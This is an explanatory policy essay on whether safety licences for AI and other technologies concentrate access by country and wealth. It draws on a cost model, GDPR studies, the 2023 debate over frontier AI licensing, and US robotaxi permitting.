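# Does safety licensing concentrate access to advanced AI by geography and wealth?

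## What a safety licence is and what counts as access

A safety licence is permission that a person or organisation must obtain before offering or using a risky product or service. Driving or performing surgery without one is illegal, and a company with a new vaccine must give its trial data to a regulator and wait for approval before selling it. Permits and approvals are kinds of safety licence. Governments issue most safety licences, but a company can also make customers pass checks before they use something dangerous. In 2026, permission rules covered some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models.

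Licences exist to prevent harm, and few people object to licensing surgeons. The complaint is that licensing can leave some people without access. Getting a licence takes money, staff and time, which suppliers can recover most easily in large, rich markets. If they then skip all other markets, the safety rule also determines who gets the technology.

### Licences, registers, liability and bans

A licence controls an activity before it begins. The OECD, a policy organisation of mostly rich democracies, advises governments in its principles, *Licensing and Permitting*, to reserve licences for activities that they cannot regulate effectively afterwards and whose harm would be significant and hard to undo. It describes the process as "go or don't go". Governments also use licences to ration scarce resources such as radio spectrum or water, but those are not safety licences, even if the forms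 look much the same.

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) defines a licence as authorisation to do something that the law otherwise prohibits, typically granted after an official has reviewed the case at some length. Registration is less demanding and closer to a "check-the-box" exercise, in which the company files its information, perhaps pays a fee, and goes ahead. For instance, people who agree to act in the United States for a foreign principal must register with the Department of Justice within ten days.

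A rule can work as a licence without being called one. Americans speak of pesticide "registration", but it is a licence, because the Environmental Protection Agency weighs a pesticide's costs and benefits before allowing its sale. Guha and colleagues point out that a disclosure requirement can also work like a licence, or even a ban, if it costs so much that only a few firms can comply.

A liability rule lets anyone carry out an activity but makes whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards. A ban prohibits the activity, with no way to apply for permission.

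Three proposals in the US Congress, none of them law, mix these instruments. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which is a licence in the full sense. The SAFE AI Act includes a rule making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Its July 2026 version, summarised in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), would have a new Commerce Department official receive registrations and incident reports and license the independent bodies that check AI developers, but it would not require licences for the models themselves.

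All three proposals would let the government block a dangerous model. A licence also makes the applicant wait for approval, so the applicant bears the burden of any delay. If the government only has a blocking power, a developer can proceed unless an official objects, so a slow regulator delays nobody but may also fail to stop a dangerous model.

### Five things a licence can attach to

Licences differ in what they attach to, and this largely determines who misses out.

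| The licence attaches to | Example | Why someone may go without |
|---|---|---|
| A place | A permit to run driverless taxis in one city | They live outside the permitted area |
| A practitioner | A doctor's licence from one US state | The doctor who could treat them holds a licence for somewhere else |
| A product | A country's approval of a new medicine | The maker has not applied there, or the regulator has not decided |
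| A user's nationality | A rule that keeps a technology from foreign nationals | They hold the wrong passport |
| A vetted user | A check on a laboratory before it may use an AI model's riskier abilities | They lack the documents, the institution or the time that the check demands |

The supplier applies for a place, practitioner or product licence. If it doesn't apply, the people who lose out never receive a refusal, so their loss is easy to overlook. Customers must meet nationality and vetting rules themselves. Guha and colleagues describe one form of vetting, the gun licence in some US states, which requires the buyer to take a safety course, meet background requirements, pay a fee and sit for an interview. Rich and poor applicants pay the same fee and lose the same working hours.

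In AI, vetted access means that only people or organisations that have passed checks may use a model, or may use abilities that the developer normally blocks.

### Access as a chain

A person has access to a technology when they can use it in practice. This requires that the use is lawful where they are, that somebody offers the technology there, that they can afford it, and that they can use it with the language, equipment, connection and skills they have.

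Health researchers have studied access for longer than AI researchers have. *Patient-centred access to health care* pairs each feature of a service with an ability of the patient, so affordability, for example, depends on both the price and the patient's ability to pay. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes between AI models that are available and those that are accessible. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was legal and free to download, but most people could not afford to run it on their own hardware, because that took at least eight high-end chips, which cost about $200,000 in early 2025, not including servers.

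A licence requirement can block access to AI even when the other conditions for access are met. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) describes a research team at a US university that won a 25-seat workspace on a commercial AI system, so price was no longer the obstacle. University policy, however, told staff to contact the IT department before acquiring even free AI products. Lavinda, who led the team, asked permission for a project limited to public or unrestricted data, got an automatic ticket number, and 18 days later had no decision. This is a single case, told by the person who was waiting, and nobody had refused the request. Permission would have let this team start work, but it would not help a team without a decent internet connection.

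Licences act most directly on whether a use is lawful. They also affect whether a service is offered and at what price, through compliance cost, which is the money, staff and time needed to obtain and keep a licence. Much of this cost is fixed, meaning it stays the same however many people the supplier serves. If a permit costs $2 million a year to hold, it adds ten cents to each customer's annual bill for a supplier with 20 million customers, and ten dollars for a supplier with 200,000. Fixed costs are also proportionally larger for small organisations, which, as the OECD notes, may have to hire professional help for paperwork that a large firm handles in-house.

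Regulators can also use licences to widen access. A coverage obligation is a licence condition that requires the holder to serve places or people it might otherwise skip.

### Frontier models and the layers of AI access

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, but there is no settled definition beyond that. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) compares the wording from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, with a rival definition that also requires capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Under the Seoul wording, a model can stop being a frontier model without changing, because newer models surpass it. Legislators prefer a measurable threshold. The original FRONTIER bill, as *Congress moves at tech pace* explains, put its first duties on any developer that trains a model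 with more than 10^26 computing operations. Guha and colleagues doubt that such thresholds last, because better methods keep bringing the same abilities to smaller models.

Most people reach a frontier model through a chat application. Businesses more often use an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model, and they usually pay by the amount of text. In both cases the model runs on machines that the developer or a cloud company controls. That lets the developer watch for abuse, cut people off, and apply safeguards, which are training and filters that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests, such as instructions for making a pathogen. Safeguards also block some legitimate work, since a vaccine researcher and a poisoner may ask similar questions.

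"Access to AI" can therefore mean several different things, and a person may have one without the others:

- using a model with its safeguards in place, which is all that most users want;
- using it with some safeguards lifted, normally through vetted access;
- downloading an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (its "weights") anyone with suitable hardware can run;
- renting computing power, to run a downloaded model or train a small one;
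- building advanced models, which takes very large amounts of computing power and data as well as scarce engineers.

A licence can be required at one stage and not at others. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers requiring government approval before training, before the release of weights, and before API access. These requirements would affect quite different people. A licence for training would burden a handful of developers, and a student using a chatbot would notice only if a model arrived late or never. A rule against releasing weights would restrict universities and small firms that want to adapt a model or keep their data in-house. The case for prior checks is also strongest for the release of weights, because a developer can't monitor or withdraw a model that other people run on their own machines.

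Some proposals grade access by capability. Under *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), anyone could use deliberately limited learning models, even anonymously, while stronger research models would require registration and frontier models would be available only to vetted organisations for vetted purposes. Everyone could use some form of AI, but access to the more capable models would be unequal. A survey that measures only whether people use AI would not detect this inequality.

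### Whose gap, and how large

Unequal access can mean a gap between countries, between regions of one country, or between rich and poor people or organisations. A single licence can widen one of these gaps and narrow another. Approving a medicine nationwide gives villages the same legal access as the capital, but does not help a patient who cannot pay. City-by-city permits can create a wide gap within a country that has the highest average access in the world. Among organisations, differences in wealth often take the form of differences in administrative capacity. Lavinda argues that universities that already have procurement and security offices may routinely turn an award of AI access into use, while elsewhere the first researcher has to find or create the procedure.

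A few suppliers can serve many users. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, warns that licensing could consolidate market power among a handful of well-resourced companies. That may well be right, and those companies may raise prices, but they could still serve most of the world. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) noted in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that the leading chat assistants were already available in most countries, although very few countries build such models. Access can also be concentrated when there are many suppliers, as happens when they all compete in the same wealthy cities.

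Access is concentrated when some places or income groups have a larger share of it than their share of the population. A licensed AI service on sale in two invented countries, Alta and Brea, illustrates how to measure this.

| | Alta | Brea |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 80 million | 20 million |
| People with access | 40 million | 2 million |
| Access rate | 50% | 10% |
| First sale | January 2025 | July 2026 |
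| Share of the two countries' population | 80% | 20% |
| Share of all access | 95% | 5% |

The ratio of access rates is 50 to 10, so a person in Alta is five times as likely to have access as a person in Brea. Researchers often have to count users instead, which is slightly different. The health study *Integrated healthcare services for HIV, diabetes mellitus and hypertension* adopts a definition of access as "the opportunity to use health services", and some people have that opportunity but don't want it. Where demand differs between two countries, a ratio based on user counts will misstate the gap in access.

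The 18-month delay can be split into three parts. Suppose the maker applied in Brea in October 2025, nine months after the launch in Alta. This delay before a maker applies in a country is the submission lag. Brea's regulator decided in April 2026, after a review lag of six months. Customers could first buy the service in July, after an availability lag of three months between approval and supply. Only the review lag is clearly due to the regulator. The maker may have waited nine months to apply because of the cost of applying, or because Brea is a small market that it would have left until later anyway.

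Regulators can cut the delay in two ways. With reliance, Brea's regulator bases its decision on the assessment Alta's regulator has already made, but still makes the final decision itself. With mutual recognition, each country accepts the other's licences as valid, so the maker doesn't need to apply again and the submission and review lags disappear. Neither shortens the three months it takes to get the service to customers.

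The third measure is a country's share of access divided by its share of population. A result of 1 would mean that the two shares were equal. Alta has 95% of the access and 80% of the population, which gives about 1.2. Brea has 5% of the access and 20% of the population, which gives 0.25.

The measures can disagree. If Brea's access rate later climbs to 50%, the ratio of rates falls to 1 and each country's share of access matches its share of population, but the 18-month delay remains, and for a cancer drug that delay may matter most. Population size also distorts the third measure. If Brea had one million people instead of 20 million and the same 10% access rate, its people would be just as badly off, and the ratio of rates would still be five. Yet Alta would have 99.8% of the access and 98.8% of the population, which looks like almost no concentration. The shortfall shows up only in Brea's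 figures, where its share of access is about a fifth of its share of population.

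## The argument that licensing concentrates access, premise by premise

A critic of licensing would look at the gap between Alta and Brea and blame the licence. That argument has four premises:

1. A licence adds a fixed cost and a delay in each jurisdiction that requires one, or for each applicant.
2. Suppliers therefore enter large, rich markets first and may skip the rest.
3. No substitute fills the gap in the places they skip.
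4. Without the licence, the gap would be smaller.

Cost and delay can explain why a supplier stays out of a place, but people there may have alternatives. To attribute a gap in access to the licence, the critic has to compare it with the gap that would exist without the licence, which nobody can observe.

### How a fixed cost becomes a skipped market

Suppose a licence costs $2 million and lasts five years, and the supplier's margin (the price minus the cost of serving a user) is $20 per user per year. Each user contributes $100 over the five years, so the supplier needs 20,000 users to recover the cost of the licence. Where people can pay less and the margin is only $5, it needs 80,000.

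| Market | Users | Yearly margin per user | Five-year margin | Left after licence costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and rich | 500,000 | $20 | $50m | $48m |
| Small and rich | 15,000 | $20 | $1.5m | –$0.5m |
| Medium-sized and poor | 60,000 | $5 | $1.5m | –$0.5m |
| Ten small, rich markets with a licence each | 150,000 | $20 | $15m | –$5m |
| Ten small, rich markets sharing one licence | 150,000 | $20 | $15m | $13m |

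The poor market has four times as many users as the small, rich one, and the supplier would lose the same amount in both. A flat charge therefore excludes people by income as well as by country size. If ten small countries share one licence, for instance through reliance, a supplier that would have skipped all ten has good reason to serve them.

Delay also raises the threshold. If the regulator takes two years of the service's five-year useful life to decide, each user contributes only $60 and the threshold rises from 20,000 users to about 33,000.

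Suppliers also have local costs that no regulator imposes, such as translation, billing and support staff. Suppose these come to $200,000 per market and the supplier earns a $20 margin per user. It would then need 10,000 users to break even without a licence and 30,000 with one. The licence would change its decision only in markets between those sizes, since it would skip a market of 8,000 and serve one of 50,000 either way. Blaming licensing for every unserved market will therefore overstate the harm.

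A licence can also reduce the number of suppliers in a market without driving them all out. Leaving local costs aside, one supplier in a market of 30,000 users earns $3 million and keeps $1 million after paying for the licence. If two suppliers split the market, each would lose $500,000. People there can still get the service, but only from one company, which can raise its price.

### Licences that only the developer needs

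The cost of a licence matters most when many people or places each need their own. If every school or clinic had to get permission to use an AI model, small ones would struggle, but they wouldn't have to apply if only the developer needed permission.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe the main attraction of regulating models instead of their uses as placing the burden on the developer and leaving users free to apply the technology as they see fit. They argue that rules on uses can be as burdensome as rules on models, and often more so, because rules on uses raise costs for the people deciding whether to adopt AI. By their count, five to ten US firms develop frontier systems, each at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A $20 million licence would add 2% to a $1 billion development cost, and the firm could spread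 that expense over customers everywhere.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reject the usual practice of using a training computation threshold to decide which models to regulate. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold in California's proposed frontier AI law of that year. They propose instead to regulate companies that spend more than a set amount a year on AI research or computing power. This would exempt small developers whatever they built, which protects new entrants but would miss a dangerous model from a small firm.

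A developer-level licence avoids restricting access by country only if one licence covers all countries. If 100 countries each demanded a $2 million licence for the same model, the developer would have to pay $200 million to offer it in all of them, and would decide country by country whether to pay, as in the table above. With a single licence, a slow regulator delays everyone equally, so the rule doesn't widen the gap between countries.

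### What Europe's privacy law did to suppliers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018. It covers any firm that handles EU residents' personal data, wherever the firm is based, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is larger. Economists have used it to study the effects of compliance costs because it imposed large ones on many small suppliers at once. Unlike a licence, it doesn't require firms to get permission before starting.

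*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) starts from a model much like the one above. A developer builds a new app if they expect it to earn more than it costs. The GDPR raises the cost and, by limiting targeted advertising, lowers the earnings. Developers who expect the law should therefore launch fewer apps even before it takes effect. Owners of existing apps, who already know what their apps earn, should withdraw them only when they have to pay for compliance.

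They tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. The number on offer reached 2.8 million in late 2017, then fell by almost a million, or about 32%, by the end of 2018. Launches of new apps fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell nearly as much, so the missing apps were not mostly ones that nobody wanted, as they would have been if developers could predict failures. Using a model in which people can switch to similar apps, the economists estimated that the drop in launches would eventually reduce the value users get from apps, beyond what they pay, by 32%. Of the 650 German developers they surveyed, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

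Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google, not the law, had caused much of the decline. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet a minimum technical standard, and it later removed those that developers had not updated. On one day in late March 2018, about eight weeks before the GDPR took effect, Google's store lost more than 116,000 apps. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, was already shrinking before the GDPR and lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after it.

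This objection badly weakens the claim that the GDPR drove a third of apps out of Google's store. It weakens the finding on launches less, because Janßen and colleagues found that they had also halved on Apple's store by late 2018, which Google's clean-up can't explain. Something other than the GDPR may still have slowed launches on both stores. The law applies to any app with European users, so there is no obvious group of unaffected apps to compare them with.

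A second body of evidence concerns the vendors that supply websites with services such as advertising, hosting and visitor measurement. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded which vendors more than 27,000 leading websites contacted when a visitor appeared to be in France. One week after the GDPR took effect, the sites' use of vendors had fallen by 15%, and vendor concentration, on an index that rises as the biggest vendors take a larger share, had risen by 17%. Websites tended to keep the top vendors and drop others, and Google and Facebook gained most in relative terms.

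By the end of 2018 both measures had returned to their earlier levels overall. In advertising, the category that regulators scrutinised most, vendor use was still 6% lower and concentration 6.3% higher. The recovery is hard to interpret because vendor use had been growing for over a decade and might otherwise have risen above its old level. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so website owners may have stopped worrying about enforcement. A licence would leave less room for that kind of recovery, since an unlicensed vendor could not legally operate.

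Other studies disagree about the direction of the GDPR's effect on concentration as well as its size. *The Impact of Privacy Laws on Online User Behavior* (2021) found that less popular websites fared worse after the GDPR than popular ones, and that the resulting concentration was still visible 18 months later. *Reciprocal interplay between personal data protection under the GDPR and market concentration* (Yang, 2025) found that the law reduced concentration in social media across EU member states and affected large companies more than small ones.

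Martin and von Grafenstein (2026) expected to find modest effects when they reviewed this literature in *Innovation and the GDPR*. They share the Oxford group's doubts about the app study and criticise several others, but still conclude that, on balance, the GDPR has significantly harmed innovation in Europe. They think smaller and younger firms probably suffer most, since larger ones have more capital, legal expertise and data of their own. The GDPR offered firms ways to reduce legal uncertainty and directed authorities to consider small firms' needs, but, according to the review, the authorities made the procedures so complex that hardly anyone has used them. Special provisions for small applicants may similarly fail to offset the cost of a licence.

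This evidence makes it likely that compliance costs burden small suppliers more than large ones, though nobody has a reliable figure for how much more. The evidence about access is weaker, because the studies count apps, vendors and website visits, and none of the results above shows whether poorer people or smaller countries lost more than others.

### Approval as a reason to buy

A licence costs the supplier money, but it may also bring in customers. The economist George Akerlof explained why in 1970, using the example of used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers don't, so buyers offer only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, which lowers the average quality, so buyers offer even less and trade can stop. Akerlof listed licensing among the remedies because it gives buyers some evidence of quality other than the seller's word. The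 political scientist Daniel Carpenter has applied similar reasoning to medicines, which patients and doctors may use more readily if they trust the regulator that approved them.

In the market that would have 15,000 users without a licence, approval might reassure enough people to raise the number to 24,000. The supplier would then have $400,000 left after paying for the $2 million licence, and 9,000 more people would use the service. The supplier would still prefer not to need a licence, because it would have earned $1.5 million from the original 15,000 users. It would be better off with the licence only if approval raised the total above 35,000 users. A supplier's complaints about a licence are therefore poor evidence that the licence reduces access.

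There is less evidence for this effect than for compliance costs. Martin and von Grafenstein list trust as one way in which the GDPR could help unknown firms win customers, but the study they cite on customers' consent involved a well-known company. When the company asked its customers for permission again under the GDPR, the share who agreed to some data collection rose from 57% to 72%, but only 3.5% agreed to let it share data with third parties. These customers had long dealt with the company, so their answers can't separate confidence in the law from confidence in a familiar name. The websites that kept Google and dropped smaller vendors may have reasoned similarly, since a large vendor can look like the safer choice when the rules are unclear.

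A licence that clearly certified quality could help newcomers more than established firms, which already have reputations. But customers would have to understand and trust the licence, and newcomers would have to be able to afford it.

### What people would have without the licence

When a supplier skips a market, people there may still find a substitute by travelling, using an older approved product or, in the case of AI, running an open-weight model. These substitutes vary widely in quality. A patient with no other treatment loses more from a missing medicine than a phone user loses from a missing weather app when dozens of others are available.

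Removing a licence requirement would not necessarily give everyone access, because companies also restrict access for their own reasons. In April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos model, which had unusually strong hacking abilities, only to organisations it had selected, though no licensing law required this. The law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* says the decision to release such a model in the United States is broadly at the company's discretion, with fines under the relevant act capped at $1 million per violation. Abolishing a licence would not widen access to a model that the company would withhold anyway. People who worry about concentration can object to companies' own restrictions too, and the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues against responding to Mythos with ever-tighter restrictions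 on access.

Governments can also act abruptly when they have no regular procedure. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a commentary from June 2026, recounts that the White House chose a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models and disclaimed mandatory licensing. Ten days later the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and Anthropic disabled them for all customers. The commentator supports AI oversight and objected to the government's use of export controls, which were fast but hard to hold to account. A working licensing system might have prevented the order, but officials might have issued it anyway.

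Without licensing, an accident could lead to a ban, which would restrict access more than a licence. Suppose a service would be useful for five years, with a one-in-five chance that an accident at the end of the first year leads to a ban for the other four. Users can then expect an average of 4.2 years of service. A licence that takes six months to obtain but removes the risk would give them 4.5 years. In a market of 15,000 users, however, the supplier would never apply for the licence, so users would get no service instead of the expected 4.2 years. The same rule can therefore improve access in large countries and end it in small ones.

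### The 2023 dispute over licensing frontier AI

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues) proposed controls for the most capable models. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is widely used, and that models spread quickly. Because penalties after the fact might come too late, they considered requiring a licence before a company could deploy a frontier model, as with medicines. They also considered a licence for development, because a thief could steal a model before its release, and companies use new models internally first.

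The proposal was narrower than many of its critics implied. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk AI activities, where other rules seemed inadequate, and warned that applying it to 2023's models could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. They suggested subsidies to limit compliance costs for smaller organisations and acknowledged that regulation "can increase the power of incumbents". They did not estimate the size of either effect.

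*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) began as an attempt to find flaws in a draft of that paper. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI education group fast.ai, argued that under the proposal most people could use only a restricted chat service, while employees of a few companies could use the full model, adapt it and build better ones with it. He also argued that a development licence would force newcomers to seek permission before they could match the leaders. He preferred to regulate risky uses, such as AI in medicine, and leave development unregulated.

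Howard's objection depends on how powerful AI becomes. If progress stalls, he wrote, licensing might let companies capture a fairly valuable market, which would be a shame but tolerable. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, restricting the full model to a few firms could give them more power than any state. Supporters of licensing worry about the same scenario because a hostile user might misuse such a model. Howard expects the many well-meaning people with open models to outmatch the few malicious ones. That is plausible for software, where defenders can use the same tools to find and fix flaws, but harder to believe for pathogens, because people can't patch their bodies the way they patch software.

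*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, also argues that licensing would be hard to enforce. Malicious developers would ignore the requirement, and falling costs would soon let more people build models of a given capability than regulators could police. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, cost less than $1 million to train. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold. They conceded that licensing only the largest models might be more practical, but said it would delay the problem by a few years at most.

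They also argued that licensing would leave only a few companies able to build the best models. Thousands of applications would then share the same security flaws, and a job applicant rejected by one employer's software might be rejected everywhere. This argument is in tension with the claim that licences are unenforceable. If many people can soon train equivalent models despite licensing, those few companies will before long have an advantage only over competitors who obey the law. That would still matter, because those competitors include most universities and small companies.

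Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, partly addressed the problem of enforcement. Regulators could license data centres, which are fewer than programmers, as well as developers. Microsoft would need approval for the facility where OpenAI trains a model, and OpenAI would need its own licences to train and to deploy the model. Smith, too, conceded that overbroad rules could lock in the dominance of a few powerful companies.

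Both sides also feared regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Established firms have a financial motive to seek it. Suppose two companies evenly split a market that earns $6 million before licence fees. With a $2 million licence, each keeps $1 million. With a $3.1 million licence, each would lose $100,000, but if one left, the other would keep $2.9 million. A company confident of outlasting its rival therefore has reason to lobby for the more expensive licence.

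Capture can also happen without lobbying. Anderljung and colleagues worried that officials would know less than the companies they regulate and come to depend on them. They suggested hiring experts, consulting a wide range of interests and making former regulators wait before working for companies they supervised. AI as Normal Technology treated the campaign for licensing as capture already under way, and Howard pointed out that many of the people who wrote the proposal had links to OpenAI and Google. Those links are a good reason to check who would benefit from each rule, but they don't make the risks less real.

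Open's *Why the Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation Is Ending* reports that in June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared frontier models to airplanes and wanted governments to block or reverse the release of those that fail safety tests. The same month, in a thread that Willison (2026) quotes, Howard accused Anthropic of using its top model for its own frontier research while trying to stop others from doing so. Howard argued that a company that really wants to slow AI development should bar itself from using its best model for such research and give everyone else access.

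Narayanan and Kapoor have since developed an alternative that they call resilience. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, argues that governments should reduce uncertainty about AI and strengthen society's ability to withstand harm, and that drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence would make matters worse. A later defence of their framework, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, calls nonproliferation "brittle" because it depends on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. It concedes that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, partly because intervening in a few AI companies is easier to justify. It argues that policymakers who don't invest heavily in resilience will have to take extraordinary measures, such as nonproliferation, that are more onerous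 and less effective.

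## Permission by place: driverless taxis

A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. By November 2026 it had about 4,000 cars and gave more than 500,000 rides a week, according to the investment research firm Sacra. People in Boston or Manhattan cannot hail one at any price, because their states do not allow it. Robotaxis are therefore a good test of whether licences tied to a place determine who gets a technology.

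### Who gives permission

The US federal government regulates how cars are built. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, so an ordinary car needs no federal licence, even if software drives it. A vehicle designed without a driver's controls breaks some of those standards, so its maker needs a two-year exemption. Zoox, an Amazon company whose vehicle has no rear-view mirrors or speedometer, got one at the end of July 2026. It was charging passengers in Las Vegas by August, according to KSL's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas*. Tesla put its Cybercab on the road in Austin without going through the exemption process, and Bode (2026), a critic of the company, reports that the federal safety regulator is investigating. Waymo at first avoided needing an exemption by fitting its system to ordinary vehicles with steering wheels and pedals.

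State laws determine whether a car may use public roads with nobody at the wheel and whether its operator may charge for rides. Some cities add their own rules. Seattle, for example, requires a human driver in any autonomous vehicle on its streets.

California requires permission from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the car may drive. To carry passengers, a company must first hold a DMV permit and then get another from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also licenses limousines and other hired cars. The CPUC (2022) offers pilot permits for test rides, starting with a safety driver in the car and no fare, and deployment permits that let a company charge.

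These permissions apply only in approved areas. A company must specify where and in what conditions its cars can drive, which regulators call the operational design domain, and it needs new approval to enlarge that area. In 2025, the DMV approved a larger domain for Waymo, which then had to submit an updated passenger safety plan to the CPUC. The table gives the CPUC's review time for four applications, using dates from the agency's status page, its approval letters and a later decision.

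| Application to the CPUC | Filed | Approved | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, first driverless service with fares | 5 November 2021 | 2 June 2022 | 209 |
| Waymo, first driverless service with fares | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 |
| Waymo, larger area | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
| Waymo, larger area | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 |

The third row comes from CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0003* (2025) and the last from the CPUC (2026) letter. None of the figures includes the time the DMV took. Waymo supplemented its 2026 application in May, so the regulator may not be responsible for all 198 days. The 2026 approval covered Sacramento, San Diego and more of the Bay Area and Los Angeles (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego*). Waymo began inviting riders in San Diego 18 days later.

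Some of the paperwork has done little for safety. The CPUC's rules for hired cars include a 19-point inspection that checks wipers and mirrors, so Zoox had to request exemptions for equipment its vehicle was designed without. Nobody contested these requests, yet a company in the pilot programme had to renew its exemptions after a year and could do so only once. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), proposed in September, would end the unnecessary requests and let staff approve several other routine ones.

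### Permission is necessary but not sufficient

The New York policy journal Vital City mapped Waymo's service against state law in May 2026. Its *Methodology* (2026) sorts the 50 states and Washington, D.C., into three groups. The last column of the table adds the cities where service opened later.

| State law on 6 May 2026 | Jurisdictions | Waymo cities in May | Waymo cities by mid-September |
|---|---|---|---|
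| Permits driverless commercial service | 28 | 11, in 6 states | 15, in 8 states |
| No statute on autonomous vehicles | 20, including D.C. | 0 | 0 |
| Effectively bars driverless commercial service | 3 (New York, Massachusetts, New Jersey) | 0 | 0 |

The 11 cities were in Arizona, California, Texas, Georgia, Florida and Tennessee. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported that service opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September. Las Vegas followed on 14 September. These openings added Colorado and Nevada to the list of states. Sacra still counted 14 cities in November, probably because it left out Las Vegas.

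The categories on Vital City's map are not independent of where Waymo operates. Vital City counts a state as permissive if it has active permits, and it dismisses older sources that had Florida requiring a human operator, noting that Waymo now runs driverless cars there. A state with robotaxis is therefore almost certain to be classed as permissive. This makes it hard to rule out coincidence by calculating the odds that Waymo's states would all be permissive by chance, which are about 1 in 200 if it had picked its eight states at random from the 51 jurisdictions.

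Better evidence comes from places that Waymo wanted to enter but couldn't. Understanding AI's *Waymo's next five cities are all in red states* reported in November 2025 that the company had done preliminary testing in Seattle, Boston, Buffalo and New York City, but had been unable to start testing without a driver. In New York City it ran eight cars with safety drivers until its permits expired in March 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed allowing limited commercial service elsewhere in the state, but withdrew the proposal in February. Claims Journal (2026) reported that Waymo can sometimes go from mapping a city to selling rides within months, but that progress is much slower where a city or state lacks rules on robotaxis. The lack of a law seems to deter the company about as much as a ban does.

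Legal permission does not guarantee service, however. In mid-September, 43 jurisdictions had no Waymo service, though 20 of them already allowed it, including Alabama, Arkansas, Kentucky and Nebraska. Waymo had also announced 2026 launches in Detroit, Minneapolis, New Orleans and Washington, D.C. None had opened by then, and the law was an obstacle only in D.C. Its rivals were not serving the places it left out. Quartz (2026) reported that Zoox planned to open next in Austin and Miami, and that Tesla had expanded to other Texas markets and Miami. Because these companies all want large, sunny, permissive cities, they leave the same places unserved. The market-entry model above would predict this for any large local cost, whether or not it came from licensing.

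Many of the other 23 jurisdictions, such as Wyoming and Vermont, would probably have had no driverless taxis regardless of the law. The law is the best explanation for their absence in the four where Waymo had already put test cars on the road: New York, Massachusetts, Washington state and D.C. Together these four have about 35 million people, although a launch would at first have reached only parts of a few cities.

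The map's categories are also rough. Vital City lists Virginia as permissive, but Understanding AI's *Unions want to ban driverless taxis* listed it in 2025 among the places where legislators had not yet acted. The map shows D.C. as having no statute, but its council passed an Autonomous Vehicle Act in 2012, and its rules allow only testing with an operator aboard, which in practice bans driverless taxis. New Jersey, by contrast, appears among the states that bar robotaxis, mainly because it offers no way to get permission and a state task force recommended safety drivers for testing. Swapping D.C. and New Jersey would leave the totals in the table unchanged. Vital City warns readers not to trust the map after a few months.

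### A strict licence with a clear path

California has stricter rules than Texas or Florida, and it also has Waymo's largest service. Vital City reports that more than a third of the fleet is in the San Francisco Bay Area, which has about 2% of the US population. The ratio of these two shares, calculated as for Alta and Brea, is above 15. Fleet size is only a proxy for access, but no plausible correction would bring the ratio close to 1.

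California's experience shows that a demanding licence need not keep a supplier out of a large market, but it doesn't show that strict licensing attracts suppliers. Waymo's headquarters are in Mountain View, and the Bay Area is rich, dense and full of people who like new technology. A company worth $126 billion can also afford a slow application for a market that size. California's experience is little guide to whether the same licence would deter a small company, or keep Waymo out of a small state.

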